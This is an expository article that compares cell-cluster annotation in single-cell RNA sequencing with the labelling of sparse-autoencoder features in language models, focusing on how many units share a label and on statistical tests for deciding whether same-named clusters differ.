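# What labels for neural-network features can learn from cell type annotation

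## How cell clusters and network features get their labels

Feature labelling means attaching short descriptions in ordinary language, such as "plural nouns" or "Byzantine Empire", to the internal components of a neural network so that people can read what the network represents. It is part of interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Most feature labelling concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Cell type annotation is a closely related practice in single-cell biology. Researchers measure gene activity in thousands of individual cells, use an algorithm to group the cells, and then decide what each group is, for example "natural killer cells".

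Algorithms produce both cell clusters and network features without labels, which are added afterwards. In both fields, many clusters or features can get the same label. Biologists have developed tests, naming rules and shared vocabularies to deal with these problems. Whether interpretability researchers can borrow them depends on how similar the two fields' procedures are, from raw data to label.

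### From a table of cells to a named cluster

Nearly all the cells of a body carry the same genes, but they differ in which genes they use. Active genes produce RNA molecules, so counting those molecules shows which genes are active and how strongly. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts them separately for each of many cells. Luecken and Theis describe the laboratory steps in *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (2019). Technicians break a tissue sample into loose cells, capture each cell in its own droplet or well, and tag its RNA with a barcode. After sequencing, software uses the barcodes to match each molecule to its cell. The result is a table of counts with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

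scverse's *Preprocessing and clustering*, a tutorial from a community that maintains open-source software for such data, starts from a table of 8,785 bone marrow cells by 36,601 genes. The software first drops cells with fewer than 100 active genes and genes that appear in fewer than three cells. It then scales the counts, because the procedure captures more RNA from some cells than from others, and keeps the 2,000 genes that vary most. Next comes dimensionality reduction. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, replaces the 2,000 gene values of each cell with a much shorter list of numbers, each a weighted combination of genes, that preserves most of the variation between cells.

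The clustering program uses these shorter lists to link each cell to the cells most like it, usually between 5 and 100 of them. It then searches the links for communities, which are sets of cells with more links among themselves than expected given their total number of links. Each community is a cluster, and every cell belongs to exactly one.

The number of clusters depends on the algorithm and on a resolution setting that the analyst chooses. *Clustering*, a chapter in a user handbook from Bioconductor, another open-source project, runs several variants on the same 4,147 blood cells. The basic run gives 12 clusters, a lower resolution gives 5, and a different algorithm gives 65. The handbook recommends treating clustering like a microscope, zooming in or out to suit the scientific aim. In the bone marrow data, the lowest of three resolutions seems to put monocytes and dendritic cells, two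 distinct kinds of immune cell, into one cluster. The highest splits the cells into more clusters than the data support.

At this stage a cluster has only a number. To name it, the analyst looks for marker genes, whose activity helps to tell one cell type from others in a given context. The usual method compares the cells in the cluster with all other cells in the dataset and ranks the genes by how strongly their activity differs between the two groups. The analyst then compares the top genes with what is already known about cell types. For example, high activity of GNLY and NKG7 suggests natural killer cells, while high activity of FCN1 and CD14 suggests a common type of monocyte. Programs can do part of this matching using published marker lists or already annotated cells. *Sketching T cell atlases in the single‐cell era* (2025) recommends such automatic annotation for well-known tissues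 like blood, and annotation by clusters for poorly characterised tissues.

Markers are weaker evidence than they look, because the same gene counts produce both the clusters and the markers, which guarantees some difference between a cluster and the rest. Luecken and Theis clustered randomly simulated data and still found "significant" marker genes, so they advise against using p-values from the marker test to validate a cluster. Markers also depend on what else is in the dataset. Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2025), in *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, give the example of Lhx1, a gene that microscopists use to find Cajal–Retzius cells, a kind of neuron. Lhx1 marks these cells fairly specifically within the mouse hippocampus, but not across the whole mouse brain.

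### From activations to a labelled feature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called its activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Under this hypothesis, a model often needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

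A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to pull the shared concepts apart. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions. Let $x$ be a vector of $d$ activations and let $n$ be the length of the list, usually several times larger than $d$. In the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder computes

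$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are the quantities that training adjusts, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, one for each item in the list. If $w_i$ stands for column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the decoder equation becomes

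$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \dots + z_n w_n.$$

Each $w_i$ is a direction in activation space, and $z_i$ is the amount of that direction in the current token. A feature consists of one such direction and its activation on each piece of text. All the features of one trained SAE make up its dictionary.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

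The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original vector. The second penalizes the total size of the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Without that penalty, the SAE could reproduce $x$ well by switching on thousands of features slightly, and none of them would need to mean anything. The case for sparsity is that, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a whole body of text may span a huge number of concepts, while any one sentence contains very few.

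Gao and colleagues make $z$ sparse more directly, with an encoder that keeps its $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for the second term, which has the side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero. They used this method to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. The number of dictionaries also grows, because each part of a model that researchers want to study needs its own SAE. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of five Gemma 3 models.

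Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers give the task to a language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used pipeline for this, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and its SAE, and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, they then showed a second language model 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens emphasised, and asked for a short interpretation. One feature activated on phrases such as "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". A further model then receives the label and a mixture of new texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. Its success rate is the label's detection score.

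The choice of excerpts affects the label much as the choice of surrounding cells affects the markers. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples are often concise and specific but miss the feature's weaker activations, while labels based on examples from every level of strength can be too broad to be useful. Later pipelines give the labelling model more information. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), it receives the five strongest contexts, some randomly chosen ones, the feature's layer in the network, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most and the ten that it suppresses most. The output tokens help with labelling features that activate in all sorts of texts but make a recognisable kind of next word more likely.

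### Where the correspondence holds and where it breaks

| Cell type annotation | Feature labelling | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Token in its text | What researchers observe |
| Gene | Item of evidence, such as an activating text or a promoted output token | What the name rests on |
| Cluster | Feature | What needs a name |
| Marker-based name | Feature label | The name |

The row for genes matches least closely. In biology, the algorithm forms clusters from gene measurements, and a biologist then uses genes as evidence to name the clusters. The corresponding measurements in a network are the raw activations, which have no known meanings to look up, so a labeller has to go back to the texts.

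A cell normally belongs to one cluster, so two clusters with the same name in one clustering have no cells in common. If a barcode seems to show two cell types, analysts suspect that two cells shared a droplet and remove the barcode. A token, however, usually activates several features at once, though fewer than 60 were active at a time in the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues studied. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines one occurrence of the word "growing" that activates four features. The top two capture the "-ing" form of "grow", but all four are needed to cover the word's role in the passage. Two features with the same label may activate on the same tokens, on partly overlapping sets or on entirely different ones, and readers can't tell which from the label.

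Biologists can also check a cluster against evidence other than gene counts. Tan and colleagues describe the type 2 cells of the lung's air sacs, which have a definite location and a roughly cubic shape, and produce the fluid that coats the sacs. Under an electron microscope, they show an organelle specific to them. If a cluster's markers include genes for that organelle, gene counts and microscopy independently support the same label. This standard is imperfect, since biologists disagree about how finely to divide cell types, and older methods gave only a partial catalogue of those in the brain. But features have no agreed outside standard at all. Gao and colleagues tried to supply one by testing whether their dictionaries contained features for 61 tasks with yes-or-no answers, covering properties such as sentiment, but conceded that the test rests on strong assumptions about which features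 are natural. Researchers can also turn a feature up and watch the model's output change, which is the nearest thing to observing a cell's function. This can support a label, but it can't show that the dictionary has divided the model's concepts in the right places, because nobody has an independent list of those concepts.

The last difference is that a cluster is a group of observations, while a feature is a direction. Joining two clusters produces a larger group, but features combine by addition. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes a top-$k$ SAE as selecting a few vectors and using their weighted sum to rebuild the input. Pooling the texts of two features that share a label therefore does not produce a new feature. Someone would still have to decide the merged feature's direction and how strongly it should activate where the two originals disagreed. Biological rules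 for merging clusters must therefore be adapted before they apply to features.

### Describing a unit and identifying it

A descriptive label is true of the cell cluster or network feature it is attached to, while an identifying label is also true of no other in a stated comparison set. On an airport carousel, "black suitcase" might describe thirty other bags as well as the traveller's own, while "black suitcase with a green ribbon on the handle" probably picks out one, though perhaps not in the airport's lost-property store. The definition has to include the comparison set because, as Lhx1 illustrates, a marker that singles out a cell type in the hippocampus may not do so in the whole brain.

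McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, draws this distinction for features and points out that critics of labels usually miss it. They mostly ask whether a single feature's label is accurate, but a fully accurate label can fit many other features equally well. The detection score doesn't show this either, because it involves only one feature at a time.

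To refer to a single feature, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses codes such as 4:attn:429, which give the layer, the component and the position in the dictionary. Once the model and the SAE are known, each code identifies exactly one feature, but it doesn't describe what the feature responds to. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) identifies each feature by model, SAE and index, and includes labels only to help the reader.

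A label can't identify a single feature if many features share it. In one collection that researchers labelled by hand, a hundred features are labelled "plural nouns". If one researcher claimed that the model "uses the plural-noun feature" to choose a verb, a second researcher who wanted to test the claim by switching that feature off would not know which of the hundred to choose.

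## Counting how many units share a label

Different units share a label throughout both fields, and the "plural nouns" features are an extreme case. This happens because labellers gather evidence in a way that highlights what a unit has in common with its closest relatives, and then describe that evidence with a small set of familiar names.

### Why related units get the same name

The usual marker test compares one cluster with all the other cells in the dataset. Suppose a kidney dataset has 20 clusters of equal size, three of which are subtypes of proximal tubule cell, the cells that line the first part of each kidney tubule. Gene A is active in 90% of the cells in each of the three subtypes, and gene B is active in 60% of the cells in just one. Neither is active anywhere else. When the test compares that one subtype with the rest of the dataset, gene B differs by 60 percentage points.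 Gene A differs by about 80 points, because it is active in only two of the other 19 clusters and so in about 9% of the other cells. Gene A therefore ranks higher, even though only gene B can help separate the three subtypes. If the three share a few dozen genes like A, the top ten markers may all be genes of this kind.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe this weakness in practice in *Discovery of optimal cell type classification marker genes*. The standard test picks genes by the distribution of their activity and by p-values, without directly checking whether those genes can sort cells into the right types. Marker lists that experts compile from the literature have a similar fault, because for the finest cell types they may only repeat the parent type's markers.

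Feature labellers reach the same result in a different way. The labelling model in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues is given information only about the feature it is labelling, so in effect it compares that feature with text in general. In that comparison, plural nouns are the most noticeable thing about a plural-noun feature, and a preference for plural nouns in algebra looks like a detail.

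Some quality checks, including the detection score, also use examples from only one feature at a time. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating feature labels, a judge model rates how specific a label is from 1 to 5, using only the examples for that feature.

The number of names also grows more slowly than the number of units. Many inhibitory neurons in the brain's cortex produce a small protein called somatostatin, and neuroscientists have long grouped them under its name. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* tracks how many clusters studies have found within that group. One of the first large single-cell studies found three, a later one found six, and the number has kept doubling or tripling from study to study. The name "somatostatin interneuron" still applies to every cluster, but it is less and less useful for identifying a particular one.

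Feature labels are short too. In the collection that McCann analysed, they average just under three words, and 73% have three words or fewer. A thousand words can form a billion three-word sequences, and even if only one in a thousand of those made sense, there would be a million labels to choose from. McCann therefore goes too far in concluding that sharing is built into the labelling scheme because there are far fewer short labels than features. Labellers keep writing "plural nouns" because it is the obvious phrase and nobody has asked them for a different one.

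### Language models that name clusters

Biologists now often give marker lists to language models. *scGPA*, a recent analysis workflow, sends up to 100 top marker genes per cluster to a language model, and the user accepts or replaces the names it returns. This closely resembles automated feature labelling.

The method does well on broad cell types. *Advancing automated cell type annotation with large language models*, a review, cites a test on a large human atlas in which accuracy exceeded 80–90% for most major types. But a test on major types can't show much about shared names, because it rarely requires a model to separate closely related types.

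Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics*, did ask for finer distinctions. They used four datasets that record gene activity at known positions in a tissue, with cells labelled by experts. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named clusters of cells from their marker genes. GPT-4o then graded each name as a match, partial match or no match with the expert label, and the researchers averaged the grades over cells. With a standard clustering method, agreement was highest for mouse kidney (0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude) and lowest for a human lymph node containing cancer (0.39 and 0.19).

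The ranking of the two models means little, because it changed in two of the datasets when the researchers switched clustering methods, and GPT-4o was grading its own names. Both models usually identified the right broad family of cells but often missed the subtype. For example, the kidney data contained three subtypes of proximal tubule cell. Both models typically recognised all three as proximal tubule cells, but frequently gave all three that same name.

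Some of the shared names in this test were wrong. In the lymph node, both models often applied "B cells" to macrophages, plasma cells and the connective-tissue cells around the tumour. An accuracy check can catch these errors. "Proximal tubule" is harder to catch because it is correct for every cluster that has it, and a grader who allows partial matches may give it some credit each time. Newer models would probably make fewer outright mistakes. But if the three marker lists contain only genes that all three subtypes use, no model can use those lists to distinguish the subtypes.

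### How far a label narrows the search

McCann measured the problem for features and called it "descriptive collision". The study used labels that interpretability researchers wrote by hand for features of two small open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The 722 features have only 235 distinct labels. Of these labels, 129 occur once. The other 106 cover 593 features, so 82.1% of features share their label with at least one other, and 40.3% share it with at least nine others. The most common label is "plural nouns", with 101 features, followed by "plural animate nouns" with 36 and "promotes singular verbs" with 25.

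To express this as one number, McCann uses mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let $N$ be the number of features, and let $g(f)$ be the size of the label group of feature $f$, meaning the number of features that carry the same label, including $f$ itself. The information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to is

$$I = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f} \log_2 g(f).$$

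The result is in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose four of eight features share one label and the other four each have their own. Identifying one feature among eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A label that belongs to only one feature identifies it, so 0 bits remain. The shared label leaves four candidates, so $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits remain. The average remaining over all eight features is 1 bit, so the labels provide 2 of the 3 bits on average. They would provide all 3 if every feature had its own label, and none if all eight shared one.

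Singling out one of the 722 features takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. The average of $\log_2 g(f)$ is 2.85, so the labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. Since $2^{2.85}$ is about 7.2, a reader who knows only the label is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for $101 \times \log_2 101 / 722 = 0.93$ of the 2.85 missing bits, nearly a third.

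With 235 labels, the information can't exceed $\log_2 235 = 7.88$ bits, however the labellers distribute them. Having too few labels therefore accounts for 1.62 bits of the shortfall, and using some labels much more than others accounts for the remaining 1.23. Extra labels would help most if they split up the largest groups.

McCann also gives a mean group size of 3.07, which understates the problem. That figure divides 722 by 235 to get an average over labels, so "plural nouns" counts once, and so does a label with a single feature. But someone who comes across a feature is much more likely to find one from a large group. Similarly, a college with one lecture for 300 students and nine seminars for 10 has an average class size of 39, but most of its students are in the lecture.

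To average over features instead, let $n_\ell$ be the number of features with label $\ell$. Each label then counts once for each of its features, which gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell} n_\ell^2.$$

The squared sizes of the fifteen largest groups in McCann's table add up to 14,588, and dividing by 722 gives 20.2. Including the smaller groups raises this to about 22. A feature picked at random is therefore in a group of about 22 on average, seven times the published mean. This is also larger than the figure of seven candidates, because averaging logarithms gives very large groups less weight.

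### Whether the collection is typical

These figures describe features chosen for their effect on particular behaviours, rather than a random sample of the dictionaries. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), who released the labels, did most of their labelling for four versions of one grammar task, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, for example after "The secretaries near the cars". They estimated how much each feature's activation affected that choice and kept the features above a threshold, which they set by hand so that the number to label stayed manageable. They did the same for a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a biography, and for two patterns that an algorithm had found in text, one of which was continuing a numbered sequence.

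A search for features that help a model choose between "has" and "have" will repeatedly find features for plural nouns. The biography classifier was trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the search there found many features for gender. The fifteen most common labels in the collection all concern grammatical number or gender, and together they cover 326 of the 722 features.

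Features probably share labels partly because of what the labels were for. In saprmarks's code repository for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the label file is mainly used to caption diagrams of the features involved in a task. An earlier version of the paper, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), explains that the full grammar diagrams show every feature separately, without merging similar ones. Anyone captioning such a diagram has good reason to give similar features the same caption. Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary with the annotator and the task of interest. In a study of verb agreement, for example, the fact worth recording about a feature is that it responds to plurals.

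A random sample of 722 features would therefore almost certainly show less sharing, but a full dictionary might show more, because a label that is unique among 722 features may not be unique among thousands. The dictionaries behind this collection hold about 1.9 million features, so fewer than one in 2,000 has a label here. We can't treat 82.1% and 70% as either a minimum or a maximum for whole dictionaries. We can treat the group of 101 as a minimum, because labelling more features in the same way could only add to it.

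Pooling the two models adds little to the missing information, even though nobody studying Gemma would confuse one of its features with one of Pythia's. McCann reports that labels provide 61.8% of the necessary information within Gemma and 80.9% within Pythia. Given the stated number of features in each model, that leaves about ten candidates per label in Gemma and three in Pythia. Averaged over all the features, the missing information is about 2.7 bits when the models are treated separately and 2.85 bits when they are pooled.

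Layers matter more, because each dictionary belongs to one component of one layer, and a reader often knows which. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 such places. Knowing the place would leave five or six candidates on average if the features were spread evenly, and more otherwise. Some groups, such as the ten features labelled "she" and the nine labelled "he", don't shrink at all because each group comes from a single place.

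McCann's counts also contain an error or omission. The paper gives 470 labelled features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, with one duplicate to remove. That leaves 746, not 722, and the paper doesn't account for the other 24. The discrepancy isn't serious, because 79.5% of features would still share a label even if all 24 had labels of their own.

The decision to count only labels that match character for character is more important. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, although few readers could say how the 41 features that carry them differ. Exact matching therefore understates the sharing. McCann also left out the notes that annotators added to 70 of the features, which may overstate it. Some notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing or several languages, details that might distinguish one feature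 from another. More than half of the 70 contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except", so the annotators evidently knew more about some features than they put in the labels. But fewer than one feature in ten has a note, so including the notes would not remove most of the sharing.

### Labels written by machines

Language models write the great majority of feature labels, and McCann did not count those. The paper predicts that features share these labels at least as often as human-written ones, because automated labellers see fewer examples of each feature and the usual detection score does not reward them for distinguishing one feature from another. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source labelling software, reported that language models and humans write similar labels, which gives the prediction some support but does not confirm it.

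Repeating the same count on machine-written labels could be misleading, because many of them are much longer than three words. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, labels one feature of Gemma 2 2B "code documentation with comments, annotations, and specific characters used in code". It labels another feature, from an earlier layer of the same model, "code structures and annotations related to repository and data management in programming". Exact matching would treat these as two different labels and find no overlap. Yet both would fit a commented script that manages a database, and someone given only that script could not say which feature it should activate. Different language models wrote the two labels, which may explain part of the difference in wording.

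Long labels can therefore score close to the maximum on the information formula without helping a reader much. A fairer count would group labels by meaning, but the result would depend on how similar two meanings must be to count as the same. The discrimination score avoids comparing wordings by testing whether a judge can use a label to tell a feature from its neighbours.

### The same calculation for brain atlases

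The formula uses only the sizes of the label groups, so it also works for cell clusters. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* covers more than three million cell nuclei from three donors, divided into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Suppose a biologist names every subcluster after the cluster that contains it. Singling out one subcluster takes $\log_2 3313 = 11.69$ bits. The 461 names can provide at most $\log_2 461 = 8.85$ bits, and only if every cluster has the same number of subclusters. The names therefore leave out at least 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven subclusters. This figure is a minimum rather than a measurement, and its match with the figure for features is a coincidence.

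*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* groups mouse brain cells at four nested levels, into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. The same calculation shows how much a class, subclass or supertype name could reveal about a cluster.

| Units to identify | Names taken from | Bits needed | Most bits the names can provide | Fewest candidates left |
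|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,313 human subclusters | 461 clusters | 11.69 | 8.85 | 7 |
| 5,322 mouse clusters | 1,201 supertypes | 12.38 | 10.23 | 4 |
| 5,322 mouse clusters | 338 subclasses | 12.38 | 8.40 | 16 |
| 5,322 mouse clusters | 34 classes | 12.38 | 5.09 | 157 |

Biologists who use a subclass name know that they are giving up detail and can look up the supertypes and clusters within it. Someone who reads the feature label "plural nouns" has no such list and may not realise that the label covers finer divisions.

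The formula also counts every unit as distinct, which may be wrong. If some of the 3,313 human subclusters result from over-clustering, two subclusters with the same name may be one cell type, and the shared name is correct. McCann allows for something similar in features, since a model may represent one concept several times as part of how it works, but leaves open how to tell harmless sharing from harmful. That takes evidence about the units themselves, which a count of labels doesn't provide.

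## Deciding whether cell clusters with the same name are one type

When two clusters of cells get the same name, the annotator can merge them, keep them apart as numbered subtypes, or look for a difference that the markers don't show.

It was probably right to merge some clusters of mouse muscle cells in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* (DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues, 2024). A standard program with default settings had produced two clusters of satellite cells, which are muscle stem cells, and two of mesenchymal stem cells, which give rise to connective tissue. In each pair, the top marker genes had similar activity in both clusters.

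Numbering clusters that share a name postpones the decision about whether they are one type. *Integrated Single‐Nucleus Multi‐Omics Atlases Reveal Lineage Plasticity and Regulatory Networks*, for example, has three clusters of milk-producing cells called Lactocytes1, Lactocytes2 and Lactocytes3. These names distinguish the clusters but don't show how they differ.

In *TNF-α induces type I IFN signalling to suppress neurogenesis* (2026), Nissen, Baig and colleagues did find a difference between clusters with the same name. They grew human brain progenitor cells in dishes and exposed some of them to TNF-α, an inflammatory signal. Of their 15 clusters, two were called "RGL-like" and four "IPC-like", after two kinds of progenitor. The researchers compared each unusual cluster with the others that shared its name instead of with all other cells. RGL-like 2 and IPC-like 4 consisted mainly of cells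 given a high dose of TNF-α, and the cells in these clusters had switched on genes that normally respond to viruses. Each condition had only one sequencing sample, so a technical difference between samples could have contributed. But in separate experiments, an antibody that blocks the relevant receptor reduced the response, which suggests that the response was real.

### How the resolution setting changes the number of clusters

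Whether there are two clusters to name at all depends partly on the resolution setting. The widely used Louvain algorithm joins two groups of cells if they have enough links between them. Let $E_{ab}$ be the number of links between groups $a$ and $b$, let $K_a$ and $K_b$ be the total number of link ends in each group, and let $m$ be the number of links in the whole network. With resolution $\gamma$, joining the groups improves the algorithm's score if

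$$E_{ab} > \gamma\,\frac{K_a K_b}{2m}.$$

The fraction is the number of links we would expect between the two groups by chance. Suppose the network has 50,000 links, and so 100,000 link ends, and each group has 10,000 of those ends. We would expect 1,000 links between them by chance. If there are 900, the algorithm joins the groups at a resolution of 0.8, the default in the popular Seurat software, because 900 is more than 0.8 times 1,000. At a resolution of 1, it keeps them apart, because 900 is less than 1,000. The formula does not test whether the difference between the groups could be noise.

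Analysts often try several clustering resolutions. *APOE4–Aβ synergy drives brain network dysfunction and neuronal lysosomal-ER proteostasis dysregulation* reports testing resolutions from 0.02 to 1.2 and using 0.04 for the final analysis, which gave seven clusters. Others cluster the cells, then cluster again within each cluster, and so on. In *Integrative Single-Cell Epigenomic Atlas Annotates the Regulatory Genome*, five rounds of this on 2.5 million mouse brain nuclei produced 17, 182, 1,041, 3,339 and 4,302 clusters.

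For *An atlas of cells in the human tonsil*, researchers looked for a less arbitrary way to choose a clustering resolution. At each resolution, they trained a classifier to assign cells to clusters, then measured its accuracy on cells left out of training. High accuracy shows that a classifier can learn the boundaries between clusters. But the classifier used the same gene measurements that had produced the clusters, so even an arbitrary division of similar cells could be easy to learn.

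### Why random data produce marker genes

Statisticians call this reuse of data double-dipping. Suppose 100 cells all belong to one type, and the measured activity of a gene varies among them only by chance. A program puts the 50 cells with the highest values in one cluster and the other 50 in a second. An analyst then tests whether the gene's average activity differs between the clusters. The averages must differ, because the program used the same values to form the clusters. If the values follow a normal distribution, the averages will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and an ordinary t-test will give a p-value far below one in a billion. The t-test is only valid for groups defined without using the values being tested.

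Real programs combine many genes, so the effect on any one gene is usually smaller, but it doesn't go away. In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) simulated data from a single group that clustering had split in two. An ordinary test wrongly found a difference between the two halves in 85% to 100% of runs. Their test, which corrects for double-dipping, kept these errors to the intended rate.

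The error is largest when the clusters are most alike. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) calculated 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters, which should contain the true difference 90% of the time. The intervals did so 91% of the time when the real groups were far apart, 86% when the separation was moderate, and only 37% when there were no real groups. For two clusters with the same name, the rate is likely to be near the low end of this range.

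Clustering half the cells and testing the other half doesn't remove the bias, because the second half has no cluster labels, and assigning them requires the same gene measurements that the analyst wants to test. Count splitting avoids this by dividing the RNA molecules instead of the cells. If a cell has ten molecules from a gene, each goes at random into one of two tables, so both tables contain every cell. The analyst clusters the cells with the first table and tests for markers with the second. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, the two tables are statistically independent apart from real differences between cells. Real counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, which leaves some of the bias in place.

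*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes two further kinds of remedy. Conditional inference, which Chen and Gao use, changes the question behind the p-value. Let $T$ be the measured difference between two clusters and $t$ its observed value. The corrected p-value is

$$p = \Pr(T \ge t \mid \text{the program returns these two clusters}),$$

calculated on the assumption that the clusters don't really differ. In the example of the 100 cells, a large difference is unsurprising once we know that the program divided the cells by their values, so $p$ is no longer tiny. Earlier versions needed to know in advance how the measurements vary together, and Chen and Gao removed that requirement. The other remedy is a synthetic null: fake data that contain only one cell type, which the analyst puts through the same procedure to see how large a difference it creates from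 nothing.

Choosing a resolution after looking at the results is double-dipping too, according to the same review. Correcting the p-values for the final clustering doesn't account for the other clusterings the analyst tried and rejected.

### Testing each split against a single population

Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, built a synthetic null into the clustering itself. Their program, sc-SHC, arranges the cells in a tree that starts with all of them together and divides a group in two at each branch point. Starting from the top, it tests at each branch point whether the cells below could be a single population.

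It assumes that, within one population, the count $x_{ij}$ of gene $j$ in cell $i$ follows

$$x_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}), \qquad \log \lambda_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the list of the cell's expected counts. The matrix $\Sigma$ lets genes rise and fall together from cell to cell, as they do even among cells of one type. The program fits this model to the real cells, simulates many new datasets from it, and divides each one in two by the same method. It then measures how well separated the two halves are. If the real halves are better separated than nearly all the simulated ones, the split stands and the program moves down both branches. Otherwise, all the cells below that point become one cluster. Clustering exaggerates the separation in the real and the simulated data alike, so double-dipping gives the real split no advantage.

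A large tree has many branch points, and testing each at the 5% level would produce many false splits. The program therefore limits the chance of making even one. With an overall error level $\alpha$ and $N$ cells in total, a branch point with $n$ cells below it gets the stricter level

$$\alpha_n = \alpha\,\frac{n-1}{N-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 10,000 cells, the significance threshold is 0.05 for the first split, about 0.005 for a split within a group of 1,000 cells, and about 0.0005 for one within a group of 100. The test is therefore stricter for rare subtypes, which also have less data. The software's guide, *Significance Analysis for Clustering Single-Cell RNA-Sequencing Data*, suggests a higher $\alpha$ when the aim is discovery.

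The method can also test clusters from any other program, so an annotator could use it on two clusters with the same name. Grabski and colleagues applied it to the Human Lung Cell Atlas and an atlas of the mouse cerebellum. They found several cases of over-clustering and recovered cell types that earlier experiments had confirmed. But in later comparisons, sc-SHC often merged too much. DenAdel and colleagues report that it put all the cells of the mouse aorta into one cluster, and did the same for the pancreas and a set of brain immune cells.

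### Adding artificial genes

DenAdel and colleagues themselves used knockoffs, artificial variables that serve as negative controls, an idea that interpretability researchers have since tried on SAE features. Their program makes one artificial gene for each real gene. It first estimates two numbers from the real gene's counts: $\lambda$, the average of a Poisson distribution, and $\pi_0$, the proportion of extra zeros. It then draws a new count for every cell, which is zero with probability

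$$\pi_0 + (1 - \pi_0)e^{-\lambda}$$

and a positive number $x$ with probability

$$(1 - \pi_0)\frac{\lambda^x e^{-\lambda}}{x!}.$$

The artificial gene has roughly the same range of values as the real one but no connection to cell type. The program adds all the artificial genes to the table, clusters the cells using real and artificial genes together, and tests both kinds for differences between every pair of clusters. If $p_j$ is the p-value of real gene $j$ and $\tilde p_j$ that of its artificial copy, the gene's score is

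$$W_j = -\log p_j + \log \tilde p_j.$$

A large positive score means that the real gene separates the clusters much better than its copy does. If the clusters don't really differ, the copy should win about as often as the real gene, so negative scores show how many of the positive ones are due to chance. The program looks for a threshold $t > 0$ at which

$$\frac{\text{number of genes with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of genes with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.05.$$

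If 200 genes score above 2 and only 8 score below −2, the ratio is 0.04 and the two clusters pass. If no threshold works for some pair of clusters, the program clusters all the cells again at a lower resolution. It stops when every pair passes.

This criterion is fairly easy to meet. The more conservative version of the knockoff rule adds 1 to the numerator, which would require at least 20 genes above the threshold. The preprint's formula omits the added 1, so a single gene can be enough if it has the most extreme score.

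The artificial genes also vary independently of one another, whereas real genes vary together even within one cell type, for example when cells divide. Clustering picks up these shared patterns, so double-dipping may affect the real genes more than their copies. *ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by generating null data that keep the correlations between genes. It takes two existing clusters and looks for reliable markers between them, which suits an annotator with two clusters of the same name. The method assumes that within a single cell type, the distribution of each gene's activity has only one peak, as Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a paper on the software.

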